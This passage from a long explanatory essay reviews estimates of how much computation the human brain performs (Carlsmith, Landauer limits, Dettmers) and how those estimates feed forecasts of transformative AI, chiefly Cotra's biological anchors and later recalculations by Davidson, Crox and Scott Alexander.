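Neither follows from Landauer's principle. A computer can avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards. For instance, a multiplication circuit can keep one of the two numbers along with the answer. In theory, any calculation can work this way with a manageable increase in time and memory, although experts still argue about some of the details. Some calculations also need a lot of arithmetic but lose no information. Splitting a number into its two prime factors is one, because multiplying the factors gives the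 number back. If the brain computed reversibly, the laws of physics would allow it to do more than a computer could match with 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Most of the physicists and computer scientists who discussed this with Carlsmith thought it very unlikely. Jess Riedel, a physicist, pointed out that perception involves throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to turn them into a decision, such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or right.

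Carlsmith is more persuaded by how much energy the brain's parts use. A spike in the cortex uses 10 to 100 billion times kT, the energy scale in Landauer's formula. One molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, releases about 25 times kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the brain's computation below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Hardware that computes with almost no loss of energy would also need extremely precise engineering, while the brain is warm and noisy and relies on chemicals drifting from place to place.

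These arguments rely little on Landauer's principle. They assume that the brain's machinery is too wasteful to get more than one FLOP's worth of computing from such a tiny amount of energy. Carlsmith thinks that is probably true, but he doesn't call the ceiling airtight because this is a judgement about biology. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible. The physicist David Wolpert expected the method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he says that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes.

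### How close the brain comes to the limit

Much of the brain's energy may go to communication rather than computation. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that neurons in the cortex use 0.2 watts to compute and more than 20 times as much to send the results over long distances. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, revised these figures to 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35.

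If only that 0.1 watts counts, the cortex can erase at most about 3 × 10^19 bits per second, about 200 times fewer than the limit for the whole brain's 20 watts. Levy and Calvert also calculate that a neuron gets about 100 million times less computation from a joule than physics allows. They measure computation in bits of information, so this can't be converted directly into FLOP. The split between computation and communication also depends on their choice to count spikes as communication, and their estimate for computation halved between versions of the paper. But the cortex would have to be far more efficient than they think for its computation to approach the physical limit.

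*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) treats the movement of single protons inside ion channels as the brain's basic logical operations, and estimates that the cortex performs more than 1.2 × 10^21 of them per second. Even if that is right, a FLOP takes many logical operations. At 512 per multiplication, the total would be about 2 × 10^18 multiplications per second. A computer may also be able to reproduce a neuron's output without simulating every proton movement, just as it can do a calculator's sums without simulating the transistors.

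*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) estimates 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle allows, which is very hard to reconcile with Levy and Calvert's factor of 100 million. Ma and Guo's figures come from a theory of how groups of neurons store information in repeating patterns of activity, which they tested in simulations. In one simulation, ten neurons fired 167 times a second on average, more than a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range for real brains. The energy used by a spike is also evidence against their figures, because a spike that uses 10 billion times kT could be close to the limit only if it erased more than 10 billion bits.

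### Comparing communication

Computers and brains both spend much of their time and energy moving data. If we could measure how much communication happens in the brain, we might be able to infer how much it computes from the ratio of computation to communication in computers.

AI Impacts estimates the brain's computing power from its communication, using a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark measures how fast a computer can search a large random network by following the links between points. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed. This gives the brain between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The eight leading supercomputers that AI Impacts examined performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the same ratio holds for the brain, it performs the equivalent of about 10^16 to 3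 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The TEPS estimate is not fully independent of the synapse count, because the brain's TEPS is the number of spikes crossing synapses per second. The method uses 500 to 600 FLOP per event instead of Carlsmith's 1 to 100, and takes that figure from the design of supercomputers. Engineers have changed the balance between computation and communication over time, and the brain evolved under different constraints, so there is no strong reason to expect it to have the same ratio.

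Christiano compared the brain with a single V100 chip instead. He assumed that each spike carries about 10 bits and estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes per second over long distances. The V100 moves 10 times the short-distance amount to and from its memory, and 300 times the long-distance amount to other chips. If the brain is no better than the chip at communication, perhaps it is no better at computation either, which would mean it performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

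Comparing memory gives a very different answer. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain has as much memory as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Moravec used memory to support his retina estimate. Computers of his time had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so 10^14 synapses at one byte each matched his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second. The V100 has only about one byte for every 3,000 FLOP/s, so the match seems to have depended on how people built computers in the 1990s.

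### The estimates together

| Method | FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses and spikes | 10^13–10^17 | Nobody knows how much detail matters |
| Moravec's retina estimate, scaled up | 10^12–10^15 | Leaves out much of what the retina does |
| Neural networks that predict retinal firing, scaled up | 10^16–10^20 | The networks may be needlessly large |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 | The share of the brain is a guess |
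| Landauer's principle (ceiling) | 10^19–7 × 10^21 | Assumes the brain doesn't compute reversibly |
| One ATP molecule per FLOP (ceiling) | about 10^20 | Assumes a FLOP can replace what one molecule powers |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | up to 10^14 | Memory points to a much higher figure |
| Communication, from TEPS | 10^16–3 × 10^17 | Assumes the brain is balanced like a supercomputer |

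Carlsmith gives the most weight to estimates from counting synapses and spikes. He gives little weight to those from the retina and visual cortex, and hardly any to those from communication, which he didn't check. On this basis, he judges that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He is also more convinced by the case that less than 10^13 would be enough than by the case that more than 10^17 is needed.

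The case for 10^15 depends on simple models of neurons being good enough, so it would be much weaker if single neurons turned out to do a lot of computing. The case against needing more than 10^21 rests partly on energy, and would hold despite many such findings. Carlsmith stresses that he trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, that his calculations are rough, and that experts have reached no consensus.

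He also warns that all these figures assume the right software, which may be extremely hard to create. He thinks computers are probably fast enough already, so we can't predict from these figures when anyone will create it.

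## From the brain's computation to a date: the biological anchors forecast

Carlsmith's figures are for the computation needed to run a human-level system, but a date also depends on the computation needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to get from the first to the second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she guessed at the training requirement from several biological quantities, which she called biological anchors, such as the computation a brain performs while a child grows up.

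Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effects, as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, but she expects that a transformative model would have to either replace people in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. She also expects that it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

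Cotra released the report only as a draft, but it was very influential. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey about the timing of transformative AI in which people deferred to Cotra's report more often than to any other source except their own reasoning.

For each of the six anchors, Cotra estimates a probability distribution for the training compute that would be enough with 2020 algorithms. The figures below are the medians.

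### One human lifetime

The simplest anchor treats growing up as the brain's training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar's training run was the largest of 2019 and cost around $1 million.

Cotra thinks the real requirement is much higher, so she multiplies the estimate by a thousand. One of her reasons is that artificial networks need far more experience than people do. At normal reading speed, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. Babies may also start life with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. Paul Christiano also compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found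 that the human versions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

The result is 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then lowers the probability that amounts of compute companies could already afford would be enough, because somebody would probably have trained a transformative model if they were. This raises the median to 10^28 FLOP. She still gives the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

Her doubts depend on transformative AI being a deep network. Some researchers expect instead that somebody will work out how the brain learns and write a program that learns the same way. Such a program should need about as much experience as a person does, regardless of how much text GPT-3 needed. It would also prove little that no company has built one yet, because companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however much they spend.

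These researchers object to the factor of a thousand as well. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need, so adding an allowance for the inefficiency of human technology may be double counting. The right factor could even be less than one. For example, if 30 neurons form a loop that produces a steady rhythm, a programmer can replace them with one sine function.

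If this is right, training might cost less than $10 million, and computation would hardly affect the date. Human-level AI would arrive some years after somebody discovered the algorithm, and the number of FLOP in a lifetime can't be used to predict when that discovery will happen.

### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra gives most weight to three anchors that take only the size of the system from the brain. How much training it needs comes from experience with artificial networks. The calculation has three parts:

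training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (for a reader, three or four words). Cotra's central estimate for F is 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, because artificial designs may be less efficient than evolved ones. D is the number of data points in training, and H is how many subjective seconds each data point lasts.

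To estimate D, Cotra first needs the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. From these ranges she settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. Larger networks need more data, and her central estimate of the relationship is

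D = 1,700 × (number of parameters)^0.8.

For 3 × 10^14 parameters, that makes about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

H is the horizon length, which is how much experience is needed to tell whether a system did well. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. For a model that predicts the next word, it is one word. For a model that handles customer service calls, it might be a whole call, and for one that writes novels and gets a single verdict on each, it might be years. The horizon length describes feedback during training, so it can be much shorter than the tasks the finished system can do.

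Cotra thinks any value from one second to several years is plausible, and divides this range into three anchors:

| Horizon | Range | Middle of range | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 |

Because she combines probability distributions for every input, her medians differ from the product of the central values. For a 32-second horizon, that product is 2 × 10^32, which is 20 times her median.

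The argument for long horizons starts from the inefficiency of gradient descent, the standard training method, which needs vastly more examples than a person does and had not improved much in this respect for decades. Cotra therefore doubts that researchers will write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. They might instead use gradient descent to find a network that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar when it selected animals that learned well. But it can take months or years to tell which of two animals learns better, and evolution's feedback came about once a generation. If training a network to learn takes equally long trials, each data point requires an enormous amount of computation.

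Researchers may be able to train a model for long tasks without waiting for each task to finish. People can approve or reject the model's individual steps along the way. A long chain of reasoning consists of short steps that a model could learn separately. Skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat strong human players in games of about 20 minutes, although its horizon length in training was only about two minutes.

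How much this helps depends on how well skills carry over. In one simple model, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to skills with the next shortest, and so on. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody had evidence in 2020 to settle which value was closer. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Some of them thought the most important tasks would need only short horizons, and Karnofsky agrees that Cotra errs toward overestimating the compute needed.

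Cotra checked whether long horizons fit what AI could do at the time. In 2020 no system could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours of play, as a person can. She assumed that such a system would need a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost around $200 million. It isn't surprising that nobody had paid that much for a machine that learns games, so the lack of one was consistent with her framework but did little to confirm it.

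### The genome

A human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, far too little to specify the strength of every synapse. Evolution searched through compact instructions for building brains, and never had to search through all possible brains. The genome anchor supposes that AI researchers can take the same shortcut. It keeps F at 10^16 but sets the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte. Since evolution judged a genome by how its owner fared in life, the horizon is long, about five years on average. At one data point per parameter, the calculation is roughly

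10^16 × (1.6 × 10^8 seconds) × (7.5 × 10^8) ≈ 10^33 FLOP,

and Cotra's median is 3 × 10^33.

A network like this would perform more than 10 million FLOP per parameter every second, compared with about 30 for the brain-sized networks above. Cotra doubts that anyone could design it without understanding in detail how genes build a brain. The video game example is also evidence against the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. The genome anchor therefore implies that a model that learns games would have cost only a few million dollars to train, and that researchers who had tried meta-learning should have made more progress than they did.

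She still gives the genome anchor a weight of 10%, mainly because it can be interpreted another way. Perhaps an ordinary large network needs long-horizon experience for only a small part of what it learns, and the size of the genome gives some indication of how small that part is.

### All of evolution

The largest anchor assumes that engineers will be no more efficient at finding intelligence than natural selection was. Cotra adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons:

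1. Neurons appeared roughly 10^16 seconds ago, or several hundred million years.
2. The typical animal since then was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s.
3. About 10^21 of these animals were alive at any time.

10^16 × 10^4 × 10^21 = 10^41 FLOP

Counting larger animals would make little difference. The 7 billion people alive when Cotra wrote performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the worms, and people did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

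Some later accounts give this anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which matches a different calculation by Ege Erdil. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that Erdil converted all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. They think it more realistic to use the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gives 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. They regard even this as an upper limit.

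Cotra counts only the computation done by nervous systems, but animals evolved in a world that a computer would also have to simulate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that this would take far more computation than the training environments of the time, which only had to store text or run an Atari game. The amount depends on how detailed the simulation is. Nuño Sempere's estimates, which Ahuja and Schmidt review, run from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and the lower figures are negligible beside 10^41. Another critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out how simple a world could be and still produce intelligent life, but gave up after about 15 hours.

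Another objection is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't show that this was likely. If it happens on only one planet in a trillion, engineers who repeated a search of the same size would almost certainly fail. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012, and Erdil thinks it could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47.

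A partial answer is that some kinds of intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows, whose lineages split from ours very long ago, can learn tasks that their ancestors never faced. Humans would still be here if octopuses were stupid, so this kind of luck can't explain why octopuses are intelligent. It could still explain the last steps from a clever animal to a human.

Cotra thinks the total computation performed over evolution is probably far more than engineers need. Natural selection worked with noisy signals, since a clever animal can easily die young, and nothing kept populations small to save computation. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the world's nervous systems perform in a second, yet it could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

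### From compute to a year

Cotra weights the anchors by judgement. She thinks the requirements are likely to be lower than the long-horizon estimate because researchers will probably find ways to shorten the horizon, and she considers medium horizons the most likely case.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
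| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

Nobody could afford the middle of this range in 2020. Karnofsky puts the price of training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days to months at about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The date therefore depends on how quickly training becomes cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out Cotra's assumptions:

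- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

Cotra also assumed that the cost of the largest training run would rise from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion by 2025, according to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*. Over the whole forecast, spending contributes about six orders of magnitude of growth, while cheaper computation and better algorithms contribute about three and a half each.

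Putting all this together gives an 8% chance that transformative AI becomes affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She assumes transformative AI won't arrive this century if training it takes more computation than evolution's total. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### A successor and a recalculation

In Cotra's model, AI arrives once there is enough compute to train it. The model leaves out the possibility that AI able to do part of a researcher's job may speed up the work on chips and algorithms that leads to better AI. Tom Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP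 in 2020.

Davidson's central estimate was that training AI to do every economic task would take 10^36 effective FLOP. Training AI to do 20% of tasks would take 10,000 times less, and training it to do 1% would take a million times less. Davidson's model predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040.

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) put newer data from Epoch AI into the same model. In Epoch AI's measurements, physical training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. The original model assumed about 2.5-fold. Cotra's three rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5 (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, if algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years).

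Crox also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation, from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then applied Davidson's gap between the compute needed to automate a small share of tasks and to automate all of them.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
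|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing for limits on spending and for more cautious scenarios, Crox's average date is 2030.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander took this work as a sign that Cotra's method had been sound apart from its growth rates. But in Crox's results, faster growth accounts for only about half of the change in the date. The rest comes from the lower requirement, which is 5,000 times smaller than the one Davidson used. Crox based that requirement on a guess about what current AI could do, and admits that the guess is hard to ground in evidence. The 2030 date therefore depends less on estimates of the brain's computation than the original forecast did.

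### What the growth rate does to the date

Alexander gives slightly different growth figures from Crox: 3.6-fold a year in the forecasts and 10.7-fold in reality. He also points out that the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. AlphaStar used 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range is close to 10^35. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, crossing that distance takes

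years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g).

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Original model, according to Crox | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | Forecasts, according to Alexander | 22 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured growth, according to Alexander | 12 |
| 12-fold | Measured growth, according to Crox | 11 |

Counting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach the target around 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it around 2032. This check is rough because it assumes a constant growth rate and ignores the early jump in spending that Cotra forecast. But it shows how a forecast with a reasonable target can still be wrong by decades.

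Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year when the real figure was about threefold. Correcting only that would raise total annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and shorten the time to the crossing from 22 years to 13. All the other corrections together shorten it by little more than a year.

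Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. By 2019, the best classifiers needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. The compute needed had therefore halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

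Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers could work directly on image classification and measure their results, but couldn't do so for a transformative model, which didn't yet exist. She said some readers would want to assume faster progress instead, and they would have been right. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the simple improvements already made. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and the most advanced AI systems work on hard ones.

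Marius Hobbhahn saw part of the problem earlier. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or improve 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, which was still too slow. He also criticised the model for treating growth rates as single values. Cotra allowed for great uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI would need, but hardly any about how fast compute would become available, so her forecast was too confident that transformative AI wouldn't come early.

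Some forecasters who disagreed with Cotra's inputs expected slower progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong records in earlier contests predicted costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put such forecasts into Cotra's model and got a later median date for transformative AI, about 2090. A commenter on Crox's article cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which is much closer to Cotra's $1 billion than the tournament forecast was.

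### How much the brain estimate matters

In the brain-sized anchors, a higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s raises the training compute required, because a larger model both performs more computation per second and needs more data. With Cotra's formula, a tenfold error in that estimate causes an error of about 60-fold in training compute.

Carlsmith's estimate from counting synapses ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Moving from the middle of that range, 10^15, to either end changes training compute about 4,000-fold. That would shift the date by nine years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but by only three and a half years if it grew 10.7-fold. The choice between short and long horizons matters more. Their median estimates of training compute differ by seven orders of magnitude, which would shift the date by about 18 years at the slower growth rate and seven at the faster one.

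Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast using only the medium-horizon network would give almost the same date as one using all the anchors. The other anchors mainly widen the range of dates.

A much higher estimate of the brain's computation would still delay the forecast date substantially. If matching the brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, the same formula would add almost 11 orders of magnitude to the training requirement. Even at growth of 10.7-fold a year, meeting that requirement would take more than ten extra years, and sustaining the growth would require far larger budgets and data centres than any so far. At 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 27 years.

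*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, links the share of tasks that AI can do to the compute available for training and running it. Its developers say that earlier work by Moravec and Cotra inspired this link. Users can set the compute required for full automation to a brain-based estimate or another value. The developers warn that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, although a new algorithm may help more at some scales of computation than at others.

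## The case that neurons are too complex to match this century

A forecast like Cotra's shifts a decade or more later if matching the brain takes 10^21 operations per second rather than 10^15. The higher figure comes from Tim Dettmers's 2015 essay *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, which concludes that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. By a singularity he means a runaway process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines.

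Dettmers wrote partly in reply to Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts he thought relied on outdated neuroscience. Counting synapses and spikes treats a neuron's dendrites as passive cables that carry signals to the cell body. By 2015, researchers had evidence that dendrites do some processing themselves, that neurons can learn without firing, and that neurons change which proteins they make as their tasks change. Dettmers thought dendritic processing alone raised the estimate of the brain's complexity by several orders of magnitude.

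### A neuron as a small network

Dettmers compares a neuron to a convolutional network, which was then the standard deep network for recognising images. These networks use filters, which are small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of an image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. Then it slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. A filter with suitable weights gives a high total wherever the image contains, say, a vertical edge.

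He starts from a standard description of neurons called the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model. In this model a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a non-linear function to get a firing rate, and then fires at random moments at that rate. Dettmers adds the dendrites, and matches each stage to part of a convolutional network:

1. A spike reaches a synapse and releases neurotransmitter. The amount released, multiplied by the number of receptors on the other side, acts like an artificial weight.
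2. Electric charge spreads through the branches of the dendrite and lingers there for a while. Dettmers treats this as a filter that covers several branches and several moments in time.
3. If enough charge builds up in a branch, it can set off a dendritic spike, an electrical event in part of the dendrite. He likens this to max-pooling, in which a network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that it can still recognise an object that has moved by a few pixels. A dendritic spike doesn't erase the weaker signals nearby, but it amplifies them until they are close to the largest one.
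4. The charge reaches the cell body, which acts as a second filter, this time over time only.
5. Even when the voltage is high enough, the neuron sometimes fails to fire. Dettmers compares this to dropout, a technique in which engineers switch off random units during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them.

On this account, a single neuron is about as complex as a convolutional network with two layers of filters. The comparison also made Dettmers optimistic about deep learning as a method. He thought that if engineers had arrived at something so similar to a neuron, they were probably on the right path but had much further to go than they realised.

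### The calculation

The estimate multiplies seven numbers. A reader, Takayuki Muranushi, wrote out what each one stands for in a comment on the essay:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Repetitions per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 |
| Time steps in the cell body's filter | 5 |
| Branches per dendrite | 5 |
| Dendrites per neuron | 50 |
| Time steps in the dendrites' filter | 5 |

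(8.6 × 10^10) × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21

Dettmers bases the five time steps on psychology. People usually need 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is about 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. He therefore assumes that a neuron combines information from the last five frames.

Dettmers's estimate is about a million times Carlsmith's central estimate, although the two agree fairly well on the number of synapses. Dettmers's numbers imply 8.6 × 10^14, about three times Carlsmith's middle value. But Dettmers assumes each synapse takes part in a calculation 200 times a second, while Carlsmith assumes it receives a spike 0.3 times a second. Dettmers also allows 6,250 operations each time, and Carlsmith allows 10. Each of these two differences multiplies the estimate by more than 600.

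Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because the model leaves out so much of the biology. For example, it omits the action potential's travel backwards into the dendrites, and he thinks including this and a related effect might almost double the total. It also leaves out the shape of the dendritic tree, processing in the tips of the axon and in dendritic spines, electrical synapses, and glia. The model includes no learning, since nobody knows how the brain learns.

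The largest omission may be the chemistry inside the cell. A human cell contains about 10 billion proteins. When neurotransmitter binds to certain receptors, it starts a chain of reactions among these proteins, which can strengthen a synapse or switch on a gene so that the cell makes more of a protein. Dettmers compares this to a network in which every unit can download and install new software for the current task. He overstates the case when he writes that neurons change their genome daily. When asked for evidence, he cited a paper about methylation, in which chemical tags on the DNA change how the cell uses its genes but don't change the DNA sequence.

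### From operations to years

In 2015 the fastest supercomputer was China's Tianhe-2. Dettmers rates it at 0.58 petaflops, or 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, on a benchmark that requires a lot of communication between processors, as most real applications do. His figure for the brain is about 1.85 million times higher, so supercomputers would have to double in speed 21 times to reach it. He gives three dates:

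| Assumption | Doubling time | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | not stated | 2037 |
| Average growth over the previous 60 years | 1.8 years | 2053 |
| Slower growth | 3 years | 2078 |

The second and third dates follow from the doubling times, since 21 doublings take 38 years at one rate and 63 at the other. The first date doesn't fit its label, Moore's law, which usually means a doubling every 18 months or two years. At those rates, supercomputers would reach the target in about 2046 or 2057. To reach it by 2037, they would have to double in speed about once a year.

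Dettmers considers 2078 the most realistic of his dates, because deep learning on many machines depends on how fast they can exchange data, and that speed was doubling only about every three years. He adds that the date could be after 2100, since deep learning uses hardware less efficiently than the benchmark does and the brain may need much more than 10^21. All these dates estimate when one supercomputer will match the brain's speed, and they don't include time for writing the software or for training.

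In replies to readers, he predicted that AI would still bring big changes within two decades, as a set of powerful but narrow tools.

About five years later, Dettmers took a more extreme position. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, he wrote that human-level AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", because chips were close to limits set by the size of atoms, heat and the speed of light. He expected at most another hundredfold improvement. He made an exception for quantum computers, which he thought might overtake classical ones around 2035. His definition of human-level AI was strict, requiring that a system never make silly mistakes. He did not rule out a system that made such mistakes but solved problems better than people on average.

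Sharma estimates that the world's AI hardware combined had passed Dettmers's figure for the brain's computing power by 2024, but Dettmers was referring to a single machine.

### Whether better algorithms could need less

A computer might do what the brain does with far fewer than 10^21 operations per second if programmers found better algorithms. Dettmers calls this idea arrogant because nobody understands the brain's algorithms. He also objects that it can't be disproved, since better algorithms could still exist however many attempts to find them fail.

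Dettmers argues mainly from evolution. Neurons use a lot of energy, and animals seem to have about as many as their diet can support. Humans could feed their large brains only after they learned to cook, which makes food easier to digest. He reasons that natural selection must have strongly favoured brains that got the most out of the energy they used. He also points out that the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, arranged in specialised circuits. Some of these circuits appear in species whose last common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago, which he takes as a sign that they are already optimal for their tasks.

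Ten years later, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) repeats the energy argument and adds that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and couldn't digest enough food if human brains were any larger. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, and argues that digital hardware is close to its own limit.

This argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Pressure to save energy should produce a brain that does a lot with 20 watts. But computers don't share the brain's limits on size, energy and redesign, so they may not need a huge number of operations to match what it does. One reader of the 2015 essay compared the argument to writing a program in a slow language, finding the smallest computer that can run it, and concluding that the program would need a computer at least that large in any language.

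Even if the brain is close to the best that physics allows, human-level AI need not be far away. The essay *Brain Efficiency* concludes that human-level AI would then have to resemble a brain and use similar amounts of computation and data. It cites the success of deep learning as evidence for this view. Whether those amounts are attainable depends on how much the brain computes, which the evolution argument can't establish.

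Image classifiers already match human accuracy with little computation, but Dettmers has a better answer to this point: human vision is for more than naming things. A person who can't name an unfamiliar plant can still judge roughly how old it is, how it would feel to touch and how much water it needs. A classifier that names the plant correctly may be unable to judge any of this. This is a good reason to distrust estimates that scale up from image classifiers, which Carlsmith also treats as weak evidence. But it shows only that those estimates may be too low, and doesn't support any particular higher estimate.

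Dettmers also discusses a comparison with flight used by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. A bird's flight is extremely complicated to describe, but engineers built aeroplanes once they understood how air flows around a wing. Dettmers accepts that AI won't have to copy every detail of the brain, and says the question is which details to include. He includes dendrites and excludes proteins, partly because the result resembles deep learning.

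### Byrnes's reply

The most detailed criticism of the calculation is Steven Byrnes's *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021). Byrnes, who researches what brain-like AI would involve, admires the original essay but thinks its formula can't be right. He warns that he has never simulated a neuron.

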